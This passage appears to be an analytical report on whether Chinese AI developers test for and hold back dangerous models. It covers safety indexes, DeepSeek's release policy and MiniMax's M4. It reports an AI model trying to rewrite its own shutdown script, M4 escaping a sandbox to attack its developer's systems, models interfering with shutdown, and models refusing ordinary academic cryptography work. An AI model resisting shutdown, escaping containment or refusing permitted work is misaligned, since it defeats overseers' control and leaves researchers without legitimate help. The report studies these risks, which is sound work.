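Politics may also affect what developers publish. In September 2026 the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote a personal blog post about how AI might change society. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu broke off a passage on communism, explaining that it might not otherwise get past the censors. The passage did not concern test results, but it shows an employee of a leading developer self-censoring a discussion of AI's future in an otherwise remarkably frank post. A company might be just as careful about announcing that its model could help attackers.

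American officials have accused leading Chinese AI companies of military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny. A company facing such accusations would have another good reason not to publish proof that its model can break into networks, since the US government could use that proof to justify new restrictions.

The political and foreign-policy reasons for withholding results apply mainly to worrying ones. A company with clean results would have less to fear from publishing them, and doing so might reassure customers abroad. So to the extent that these reasons explain why Chinese developers withhold results, the withheld results are more likely to be bad.

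Up to September 2026, the share of Chinese developers that would have published nothing after testing for dangerous capabilities was probably nearer 90% than 20%. If it was between 60% and 90%, a developer's silence lowers the probability that it tested from 50% to between 38% and 47%. The 60% to 90% range is a judgement, since nobody has measured the share. For thorough tests, 50% may be too high a starting point, because no rule required them and SemiAnalysis found cyber or biological tests in only three documents. These are stronger reasons than the silence itself to doubt that most developers tested thoroughly.

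A Chinese developer's failure to publish safety results is becoming more informative. In the weeks before December, Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model, including independent tests of frontier risks. It was the first major Chinese AI company to do so, according to Thorbecke. DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control, although the model had been available since at least June. If other companies follow Tencent, a developer that still publishes nothing will find it harder to explain why.

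The same reasoning applies to American companies, with different numbers. OpenAI and Anthropic routinely publish results for new frontier models, so a release from either without any cyber results would be strong evidence that something was wrong. xAI publishes much less, so an omission there would be weaker evidence about the particular model.

### What the transparency and safety indexes reward

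Two well-known indexes turn evidence like this into scores. The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June and averaged the grades of seven experts, including Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The highest possible score is 4.3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
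|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | D | No |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | D- | No |

The five American companies average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two points apart, so a company's country is a poor guide to its score. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not respond to the survey, but neither did xAI or the French company Mistral.

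These scores depend heavily on disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. The risk-assessment grade is meant to reflect the tests companies have carried out. But reviewers can only grade tests they know about, so DeepSeek could have received an F even if it had tested every model thoroughly in private.

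The Future of Life Institute says that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek in its index largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. It describes leaving catastrophic risk to government guidance as "complete passivity". The index is therefore more useful for finding out what each company publishes than for predicting which would hold back a dangerous model.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The 2025 edition included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before, and companies revealed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

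IBM came first on the index with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared last place with 14. IBM's score shows that it documents its models well, but IBM doesn't make frontier models and hasn't had to decide whether to withhold one. Because the index measures openness, a developer could score well by documenting a dangerous model thoroughly and publishing its weights.

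## What have Chinese developers promised to do before a release?

Until late 2026, most promises Chinese developers had made about dangerous capabilities were collective and vague. On 3 December DeepSeek published a much more specific policy. The company lists four kinds of severe risk, assigns each model one of three levels for each, and states the level at which it will keep a model's weights private unless it finds a margin of safety. The policy's main weaknesses are that the levels move when competitors release new models and that DeepSeek's own staff judge whether the margin is large enough.

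### The collective promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the AI Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to CAICT, organised the commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that DeepSeek and Moonshot had just released reasoning models that competed with OpenAI's o1.

The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test models for risks before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier safety. An updated version of the commitments, launched in Shanghai in July 2025, added promises to cooperate internationally and guard against frontier risks.

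The Chinese commitments don't set a level of risk above which a company must not release a model. A company could therefore test a model, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments. Some companies had gone further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and 13 others promised to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

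The commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty. SemiAnalysis counted published safety results and found none for 93% of Chinese reasoning models, most of which came out after the signing. This is a rough check, and not every company in the count had signed, but the promise of openness seems to have changed little.

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in July 2025, is more useful. Developers can use it as a template for their own policies. It sets two thresholds for each danger. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line is a level of risk developers must not cross. Below the yellow line, developers can release a model normally and monitor it. Between the lines, they should strengthen safeguards and control who uses the model. Above the red line, they should suspend development or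 deployment. The project page, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, groups dangers partly by the source of the threat, separating misuse by outsiders from loss of control.

The laboratory tested recent models against the thresholds. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that no model had crossed a red line and none had reached the yellow line for cyberattack. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and the testers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. The results are from nine months before Mythos Preview, so they are a poor guide to today's models, but they show that testers can apply the thresholds.

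No developer has to adopt the framework, and nobody checks whether those that cite it follow it. It has had some influence, though, as DeepSeek's policy refers to the red-line categories in version 2.0, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Concordia AI, which helped write the red lines, is also the nearest thing to an outside checker. DeepSeek commissioned it to assess V4 Pro, and it published the results on 25 November, according to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026). Commissioned assessments are common in the United States too, but they're weaker evidence than tests by someone the developer didn't choose.

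### What DeepSeek promised

The 12-page document is a public summary of an internal policy, so DeepSeek's staff presumably use a more detailed version. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. These areas, and the term "systemic risk" in the title, closely match the European Union's rules, so DeepSeek probably wrote the policy partly with those rules in mind.

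DeepSeek's broad definition of loss of control includes self-replication, self-improvement, deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛* (赵, 2026).

Before a release, DeepSeek's testers are to answer three questions in each area: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second question matters because a model that can deceive people but rarely tries is less dangerous than one that often does. DeepSeek makes this distinction itself, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026).

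DeepSeek will approve hosted services and open weights separately, because the answer to the third question depends on the release channel. It will also switch off its hosted service's filters when it tests any model it plans to publish. In Concordia's assessment, V4 Pro tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the filters and 12% with them.

DeepSeek then compares the model with two reference groups, the strongest models anyone can download and the leading hosted models worldwide. The comparison gives a level for each risk area:

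| Level | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek must do before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | Do a red-line analysis; apply strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; finish the tests without guardrails and consider releasing in stages; get the ethics committee's explicit approval |
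| L3 | At or above the leading hosted models | Find, through a red-line analysis, a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and record it internally; get the committee's approval |

For each harm, the staff record how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain they are and why, how much risk the release would add, and how much it would contribute to risk that builds up over time. If they find the remaining risk unacceptable, DeepSeek will not go ahead with that release. It can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

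DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that they come from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that the committee may invite outside experts when necessary. China's trial rules on ethics review also set a minimum of seven members, but they call for one from outside the organisation. DeepSeek says it separates the teams that test models from those that manage releases, but all the committee's members appear to work for the company, which benefits from releasing its models.

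DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with each general-purpose release. In it, DeepSeek is to confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those of outside testers, and explain the decision to release. This could become the most useful part of the policy for outsiders, because anyone can see that DeepSeek has broken its promise if a future card leaves out cyberattack or gives no reasons for the release.

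Some of the other safeguards are weaker than they sound. DeepSeek says its licences and terms of use will cover the four kinds of harm, but it publishes most of its weights under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use the software. Criminals would ignore such a restriction even if it existed. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising because its effects remain in the weights.

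The guardrail-free test shows how the downloaded model behaves as published, but not how it behaves after someone trains away its refusals. A thorough test would include that step. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, when it trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and cyberattacks and measured the result. None of the three conditions for L2 explicitly requires such a test.

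### A dangerous hacker with average grades

DeepSeek sets the level separately for each risk area and ignores a model's overall ranking. To see why, suppose it has built a model that is mediocre overall but as good at cyberattack as any hosted model in the world. The scores here are invented, and a higher score means a greater ability to cause harm:

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading hosted model | Level |
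|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 72 | 60 | 72 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 41 | 50 | 65 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 55 | 70 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 45 | 52 | 68 | L1 |

Under the policy, the new model's cyberattack score puts it in L3 for that area. A rule based on averages would put the model in L1, because its average score of 54 is slightly below the strongest open-weight model's 54.25. DeepSeek could then publish the weights after a normal assessment.

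DeepSeek's staff would next have to decide how close the model is to the red line for cyberattack. Suppose the line is the ability to let a beginner break into a well-defended company network. With the filters off, the testers find that the model can help a beginner break into a simulated network with weak defences, but usually fails when the defences are good. The staff might conclude that there is a safety margin, write down their reasons and ask the committee to approve the release.

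If the model's hacking attempts often succeed against good defences, DeepSeek's own rule bars it from publishing the weights. It could still offer the model as a hosted service if the filters reduce the risk enough, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Or it could train the model to be worse at hacking, test it again and publish the weakened version.

The policy works well in this example. DeepSeek would have spotted the dangerous ability, tested the model in the form attackers would get, and been able to earn money from the model without publishing it.

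### What happens when a competitor releases first

Now suppose that DeepSeek holds the weights back, and three months later another company publishes the weights of a model that scores 75 for cyberattack. DeepSeek's model hasn't changed, but its 72 is now below the strongest open-weight model, so it falls from L3 to L1. DeepSeek no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval to publish for that risk area. (It would still need both for manipulation, unless the other company's model is ahead there too.)

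A new hosted model can also lower a model's level. If a competitor launches one that scores 80 and nobody publishes new weights, DeepSeek's model drops from L3 to L2.

The best defence of this design is that a release should count as dangerous only to the extent that it adds risk. If attackers can already download a model that scores 75, one that scores 72 gives them little more. If DeepSeek withheld the second model, it would lose users and deprive researchers of a useful tool without protecting anybody. Anthropic defended Fable 5 in much the same way in June.

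Comparisons are also practical. Nobody knows exactly what test score corresponds to a real danger to power grids or hospitals, but it is fairly easy to tell which of two models is better at breaking into a simulated network. Using comparisons also means DeepSeek does not have to rewrite its levels every few months as models improve.

The objection is that the standard weakens as other developers release models. Suppose several developers follow the same rule, and each in turn publishes a model 5% better at cyberattack than the strongest one available for download. Each release adds only a little risk, but after ten releases the strongest open-weight model is 63% better than at the start. DeepSeek's red-line analysis should stop this at some point, since it applies to every L2 model and accounts for accumulated risk. But if one careless developer publishes a model beyond the red line, every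 weaker model becomes L1 and needs only the normal assessment.

A less capable model can also add risk if it is cheaper to run. If the model that scores 75 needs a rack of expensive chips and DeepSeek's model, which scores 72, runs on a single machine, publishing DeepSeek's model would make the ability available to far more attackers. A level based only on ability would not reflect this, although DeepSeek's staff could consider it when they estimate how much risk the release adds.

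The defence mostly fails for loss of control, because each additional AI system that resists shutdown is another that might escape. DeepSeek nonetheless sets the level for loss of control by the same comparison it uses for cyberattack. A fixed threshold would be better for this risk.

The levels also mean fewer restrictions for a developer that lags behind its competitors. If DeepSeek's next model is as good at cyberattack as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, it would probably be L2, because American companies have since released stronger models. DeepSeek would still have to do a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval, but only L3 models must have their weights kept private unless there is a recorded margin. As long as Chinese models remain several months behind, DeepSeek may rarely have to apply its strictest rule.

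It's also unclear how DeepSeek will measure the leading hosted models, since it has no official access to Claude or to the strongest American cyber capabilities. If DeepSeek tests the public versions, their safeguards will block many attacks and make them look less capable than they are. Its own unfiltered model would then seem closer to the frontier, which could push it into L3. Using American companies' published scores would remove that bias and make L3 rarer.

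### Who decides that the margin is large enough

According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek uses expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits to decide how close a model is to a red line, and doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis for its most capable models. Judgement is hard to avoid because tests can't measure some relevant facts, such as how many people would misuse a model. But relying on it makes it easy to claim compliance with the L3 rule. Experts could honestly disagree about whether the same results leave a sufficient margin, and a committee under pressure to release could choose the more convenient opinion.

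The summary in the model card is a partial remedy. If a card reports that a model broke into most of the defended networks it faced, and DeepSeek publishes the weights anyway, outsiders can dispute the decision. They can also test the weights themselves, but only after the release. DeepSeek could make the rule much stronger by having an outside group review the margin before release, even if it kept the dangerous details private.

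程 thinks the real test will be whether DeepSeek keeps evaluating its models without guardrails, how it measures the margin, and whether it can contain problems found after release. 刘 doubts that companies will keep voluntary commitments when these conflict with their commercial interests. Both concerns apply equally to American developers.

### How the policy compares with OpenAI's and Anthropic's

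OpenAI's safety framework is its Preparedness Framework, which it revised in April 2025. Anthropic's is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026. The main differences from DeepSeek's policy are these:

| | DeepSeek | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Cyberattack, chemical and biological, manipulation, loss of control | Cyberattack, biological and chemical, AI that improves itself | Help with weapons of mass destruction, AI that automates AI research |
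| Basis of the levels | Comparison with other models, then a red-line analysis | Descriptions of dangerous abilities | Descriptions of dangerous abilities |
| Rules specific to open weights | Detailed | Few | Few |
| Who decides | Internal ethics committee, for open weights at L2 and L3 | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Chief executive and a designated safety officer |
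| Effect of competitors' releases | Can lower a model's level automatically | OpenAI may relax its requirements, subject to conditions | Can affect whether Anthropic delays development |

DeepSeek's policy is better on open weights than the American policies, as expected from a company that publishes most of its models. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its framework in April 2025 and now handles through other rules, and makes cyberattack a main category, which Anthropic's policy does not.

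OpenAI is easier to hold to its levels than DeepSeek is. A model at OpenAI's "critical" level for cybersecurity stays there whatever competitors publish. The company may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, but it must confirm that the risk has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. DeepSeek's levels change without any announcement. DeepSeek could fix much of this by adopting OpenAI's conditions and saying in the model card when a competitor's release has lowered a model's level.

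The American frameworks also cover earlier stages of development. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the critical level, and in 2026 it paused training for safety reasons. DeepSeek says its policy covers a model's whole life, and it promises to protect its weights from theft. But its three levels apply when it wants to release a model, so they would not stop it from training a dangerous one or using one internally.

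DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic can all change their rules. DeepSeek says its framework can evolve, in a passage quoted in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened earlier promises to pause. California law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. The state can fine them if they don't. China has no equivalent law, so DeepSeek would mainly risk its reputation if it ignored its policy or quietly rewrote it.

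### What Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba have disclosed

Other leading Chinese developers have said more about individual models than about what they will do in future. ChinaTechNews reported that DeepSeek's policy was the first frontier-risk policy in China designed specifically for open weights. If that is correct, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba had no comparable policy when it came out.

On 24 October Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and planned to publish the weights by 4 November (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). It did so partly by cutting hacking material from the model's data, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). DeepSeek includes the same kind of step, removing a dangerous ability, among its options when it finds a risk unacceptable.

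This is a sensible precaution for an open model, but it makes Moonshot's model less useful to security teams that want to find and fix flaws in their own software. It is unclear how much hacking ability remains. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is also better at coding, and better programmers need less help to learn hacking. To judge the precaution, outsiders would need to know how the model scored on cyberattack tests before and after the change, and how much training it takes to restore the lost ability.

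Moonshot's announcement is evidence that the company looked for a dangerous ability and gave up some performance to reduce it. The announcement does not commit Moonshot to doing so again, and it sets no level of hacking skill at which the company would keep the weights private.

Tencent's 81-page system card for Hy4 gives outsiders far more to examine than the general statements in the 2024 commitments. But a system card describes a model the company has already decided to release, so it can't show what result would have led Tencent not to release it.

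Alibaba, which got an F for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's index, has promised less. It has continued to publish weights, including those of Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December, according to a headline in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). That model has about 35 billion parameters, far fewer than Moonshot's, which is in the 3-trillion class, so it probably called for fewer precautions. A promise from Alibaba about its largest models would be more informative than this release.

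## Have Chinese developers held back a capable model?

Until late 2026 there was no public sign that a leading Chinese developer had held back a capable model for safety reasons. The first good candidate is MiniMax's M4, launched on 3 December. MiniMax weakened the model's hacking skills in the public version and said it would publish the weights only after safety evaluations. As of 8 December it had not published them. This is a real precaution, but MiniMax has sacrificed little for it so far, and part of it also suits the company's business.

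### The record before M4

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that the model could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks a model carries out by itself. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic also uses Opus 4.8 to handle requests that Fable 5's filters flag, so it evidently thought a model of that ability was safe enough to sell. If developers need to take precautions only against abilities their models have, Z.ai did nothing unusual by offering GLM-5.2 as a hosted service. But Z.ai also released GLM-5.2's weights without publishing any cyberattack test results, whereas Anthropic kept the weights of Opus 4.8 private.

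DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another open model, was available by June, months before DeepSeek published the outside assessment of whether it could escape human control.

Moonshot took more care with Kimi K3.1 Pro, reducing its hacking ability before release. But the company planned to publish the weights within 11 days of announcing the model, and they were available by early December, so it didn't hold the model back for long.

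Chinese developers released 16 models in September, when American executives were urging a slowdown. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at about the same time. The Chinese total is weaker evidence of recklessness than it sounds, because a small model or a minor update calls for little restraint. The total also doesn't show how many of the 16 had dangerous abilities and open weights, which matters more.

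Some Chinese models stayed closed in 2026, but for business reasons, so private weights alone are not evidence of caution. MiniMax kept the weights of M2.7 private when it launched the model in March, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5 Turbo. The ciw.news article *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* explains that free weights had helped Chinese companies win over developers, while closed models help them make money.

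### What MiniMax reported about M4

M4 is one of the strongest Chinese models. MiniMax says in its launch post that M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and is at the frontier of both Chinese and open-source models. Artificial Analysis gave it 47 points, level with Kimi K3.1 Pro and far above the 19 points of MiniMax's previous flagship, M3 (凤凰网, *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中*, 2026). The scale has evidently changed since April, when the best open models scored 54. MiniMax concedes that M4 is well behind the most advanced foreign models (Antipov, *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков*, 2026).

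The company says it discovered M4's dangerous abilities during benchmark tests and reinforcement learning. Ma lists three:

- M4 broke modern, peer-reviewed encryption schemes that nobody was publicly known to have broken.
- It found and patched many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used kinds of open-source software.
- It combined several flaws to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running a model safely, and to attack MiniMax's own systems. The company then strengthened its defences.

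The third finding is the most worrying, but its meaning depends on what MiniMax had asked M4 to do, which is unclear from Ma's account. The escape shows skill at hacking even if testers told M4 to try it. If M4 escaped while working on something else, the escape also shows a loss of control, like the incident that contributed to OpenAI's training pause in August.

MiniMax's head of AI safety said that an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026), which summarises a *South China Morning Post* report. NIST runs competitions to choose encryption standards, and most submissions never become standards. Breaking a rejected submission doesn't compromise the encryption people use, but the same skills might also work against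 that encryption.

### A second model that stayed inside the company

MiniMax has another model, MIM, that is easy to confuse with M4. On 20 November the company described using MIM, an internal research model, to attack encryption schemes. It tested MIM on a collection of entries to NIST competitions that includes 135 publicly reviewed schemes with no known practical attack. MIM broke several of them, one in under a tenth of a second on a single processor core.

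The affected schemes don't include mainstream standards such as AES or RSA, according to CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026). MIM has no public weights or programming interface, but qualified researchers can request access by email.

TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) reports that MiniMax released papers and code for the attacks. Outsiders can run the code to confirm that the attacks work, but they can't check how much MIM contributed to them because they don't have the model.

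It's unclear how MIM and M4 are related. Both are reported to have broken NIST submissions, so MIM might be a specialised version of M4, or press accounts may have confused the two. Until MiniMax explains, MIM's published results shouldn't count as evidence of what M4 can do. Keeping MIM internal also shouldn't count as holding back M4, since companies often have research models they never meant to sell.

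### What the public gets, and when

MiniMax offers the public a version of M4 with weaker cyberattack capabilities through its coding product and API. CoinLab reports that a full "cyber edition" will go only to vetted research institutions, which Ma describes as a limited number of "compliant" institutions inside China. This excludes foreign defenders, just as Anthropic's Project Glasswing excluded Chinese security companies, even though open-source software with the same flaws runs in both China and the United States.

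MiniMax still plans to publish the weights after internal and third-party safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). Its safety head has apparently suggested that some AI may need to stay restricted and closed because of the danger to encryption. But the company's stated plan for M4 is a delay, which had lasted five days by 8 December. Moonshot had planned to take up to 11 days over Kimi K3.1 Pro.

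A lot depends on whether MiniMax weakened the public version by adding filters, which won't come with the downloaded weights, or by training the skills out of the model. The evaluators should test which it did before MiniMax publishes anything.

### Safety, business or pressure from the authorities?

A company might restrict a model because it's dangerous, because doing so is good for business, or because officials want it to. These motives can coexist, but they predict different behaviour:

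| Explanation | What we would expect at launch | What we would expect later |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Specific dangers; limits aimed at those dangers, even if customers lose something useful | Published evaluation results; weaker weights, or none, if the results are bad |
| Commercial advantage or publicity | Much talk of danger; limits that protect revenue or raise prices | Weights that stay private after the evaluations, or appear once a newer model is on sale |
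| Pressure from the authorities | Similar limits at several companies at once; access decided along political lines | Limits that stay even when the company would gain by lifting them |

The weakened hacking skills fit the safety explanation best. MiniMax named particular abilities, reduced them in a product it sells mainly for programming, and repaired its own systems after the tests. The reductions make the product worse for users who want help finding flaws in their own software.

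The delay to the weights is harder to interpret, because MiniMax badly needed a commercial success. It lost $358 million in the first half of 2026, and 63% of its revenue came from its developer platform and other business services, as 钛媒体's *M4给MiniMax续命* reports. Once the weights are public, other companies can host M4 and compete for those customers. MiniMax had also kept the weights of M2.7 private at launch without citing any danger.

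But a delay of a few weeks would protect little revenue. The platform and business services brought in about $74 million in six months, or $2.8 million a week. At that rate, a three-week head start would protect at most about $8.5 million, less than the company spends on research and development in one week. M4 may earn more than its predecessors, but the commercial explanation is strong only if the delay lasts for months.

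Publicity is another possible motive. MiniMax's shares had fallen about 93% from their March high by 25 November, then rose nearly 40% over two trading days around the launch. But half of that rise came on 3 December, before the launch, and 钛媒体's long analysis attributes the recovery to M4's performance and its use of Chinese chips, without mentioning the restriction. The November post on MIM didn't obviously impress investors, since the shares reached their low five days later. MiniMax also isn't using scarcity to charge more for the public version. A typical test task costs $1.74 on M4 and $3.68 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis's calculation, reported by 凤凰网.

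The evidence for official pressure is circumstantial. In July, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought Chinese regulation might soon change. By December several companies had announced limits within a few weeks of each other, and MiniMax was reserving M4's full abilities for domestic institutions. But the companies may have tightened their rules together because their models reached similar abilities at about the same time, or because they copied each other. Ma quotes a Chinese academic who calls the new rules "self-initiated", but this is weak evidence against official pressure, because a party newspaper would probably describe them that way even if officials had pushed for them.

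Safety is therefore the most likely main reason for weakening the public version, though that motive may include fear of being blamed for an attack. The reasons for delaying the weights are still unclear. The safety explanation will become much more plausible if MiniMax publishes a weakened model along with the evaluators' results. If its next model, M4.1, goes on sale while M4's weights are still private and the evaluations unpublished, the commercial explanation will become more plausible.

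### Applying the same test to American restrictions

Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April also drew suspicion from a Chinese technology account, which saw it partly as a way to charge premium prices. Some evidence supports this view. Axios reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, and that Aisle, a security company, claimed its own AI system had beaten Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells a competing product, so its claim deserves the same suspicion as Anthropic's.

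Anthropic, however, named a specific danger and gave the model to organisations that could fix the flaws. It also gave up more than MiniMax has, since the public waited about two months for a comparable model from Anthropic, while MiniMax sold M4 from the first day. Safety looks like a major reason in both cases, but both companies could also benefit from being known for a model too powerful to release in full.

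Official pressure is much better documented in the United States. Grubbs (2026), in *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, describes a recent case involving cryptography. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged an immediate move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers, citing undisclosed discoveries by AI companies. Two days later the *Financial Times* reported that the agency had asked leading developers to pause their work on breaking encryption and leave any remaining work to small teams cooperating with it. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in encryption already in use. They said they would limit access to their findings, withhold their methods and add safeguards to their models.

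OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since said that Washington wants to oversee such work. Ingham (2026) reports in *Altman says US government will set rules for AI cryptography work* that the agency is considering security clearances for the researchers. So the American limits on cryptography fit the third explanation better than anything known about M4 does. This may partly reflect what journalists can find out. An American official's request to a company often reaches the press within days, while a Chinese official's request might never do so, so the lack of reports about pressure on MiniMax is only weak evidence that there was none.

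MiniMax had also decided by 20 November, 12 days before the American agency's warning, to keep MIM internal. It can't simply have been copying the American response when it made that decision, although the warning may have influenced what it said about M4.

Grubbs, an academic cryptographer, thinks the American restrictions could do great harm. He agrees that the safety concerns are legitimate, but colleagues have told him that leading models now refuse ordinary academic work they would have helped with weeks earlier. He fears that the National Security Agency could gain control of a field it has long wanted to restrain. MiniMax plans to choose which domestic institutions get the full M4, which raises a similar problem for independent researchers in China and excludes those abroad.

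### How M4 compares on the six parts of a precaution

| Part | What MiniMax did or announced | What outsiders can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Found serious cyber and cryptographic abilities before launch | How hard it tested, and whether it looked for biological risks |
| Threshold | Weights to wait for evaluations | Which result would keep them private |
| Power to block | Limited the public version and delayed the weights | Who decided, and whether they could refuse for good |
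| Safeguards | Weakened cyberattack skills; full version for selected institutions | How easily users can get round the limits |
| Disclosure | Described the abilities in general terms | The details behind the claims about M4 |
| Outside oversight | Promised third-party evaluations before publishing the weights | Who the evaluators are, and whether MiniMax must follow their advice |

MiniMax does best on safeguards. Limiting dangerous skills in a public service and giving the full version to selected users is close to what Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. MiniMax also acted before it reached the frontier, since it says its model is well behind the best foreign ones. It does worst on the threshold because it named no binding one, and an evaluation is only a formality if no result would stop the release. Anthropic named none for Mythos Preview either, but it could still correct a mistake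 because it had no plan to publish the weights. MiniMax won't be able to do that once it publishes M4's weights.

M4 disproves the claim that Chinese developers never restrict a model because of what it can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they would. Suppose a reader starts by treating every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After one case of restraint, the reader's average estimate rises from 50% to 67%, but it is still very uncertain, with a 90% chance that the true frequency is between 22% and 97%. If the reader also counts GLM-5.2 as a case in which a developer should have shown restraint and didn't, the estimate falls back to 50%.

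Even this treats M4 as a complete example of restraint, which it won't be if MiniMax publishes the full model in a few weeks. The public record is also selective. MiniMax chose to announce what it did, but outsiders wouldn't know if a company quietly cancelled a dangerous release or ignored a bad test result.

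## What do independent tests of Chinese models show?

Outside groups in China, the United States, Britain and Japan tested leading Chinese models in 2026. They found that the best of these models are good at hacking, though weaker than the best American ones, and that users can often get past their safeguards. Some of the models also interfered with attempts to shut them down. It is harder to say whether they are less safe than equally capable American models released in the same way, because the main tests didn't make that comparison.

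### Capability, refusal and behaviour

News reports often run together three findings that need different tests.

Capability is what a model can do at its best. To measure it, testers switch off as many safeguards as they can and set hard tasks, such as breaking into a simulated network. Refusal is how reliably a model declines harmful requests. To measure it, testers leave the safeguards on and make such requests, first plainly and then in ways meant to get round the safeguards. Behaviour is what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Testers leave it to do an ordinary job and watch whether it breaks rules, hides what it is doing or resists being switched off.

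How useful a model is to an attacker depends on both its capability and how often it refuses. Suppose one model succeeds in 60% of the attacks it attempts but refuses 95% of requests to attack, while a second succeeds in 20% and refuses 10%. The first carries out 3% of the attacks people ask for and the second 18%, so the less capable model is six times as useful to criminals. But if the first model's developer publishes the weights and someone trains away the refusals, it would carry out 60%.

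A model's bad behaviour can cause harm even if every user is honest, so a filter that looks for malicious requests may miss it.

### DeepSeek and the shutdown tests

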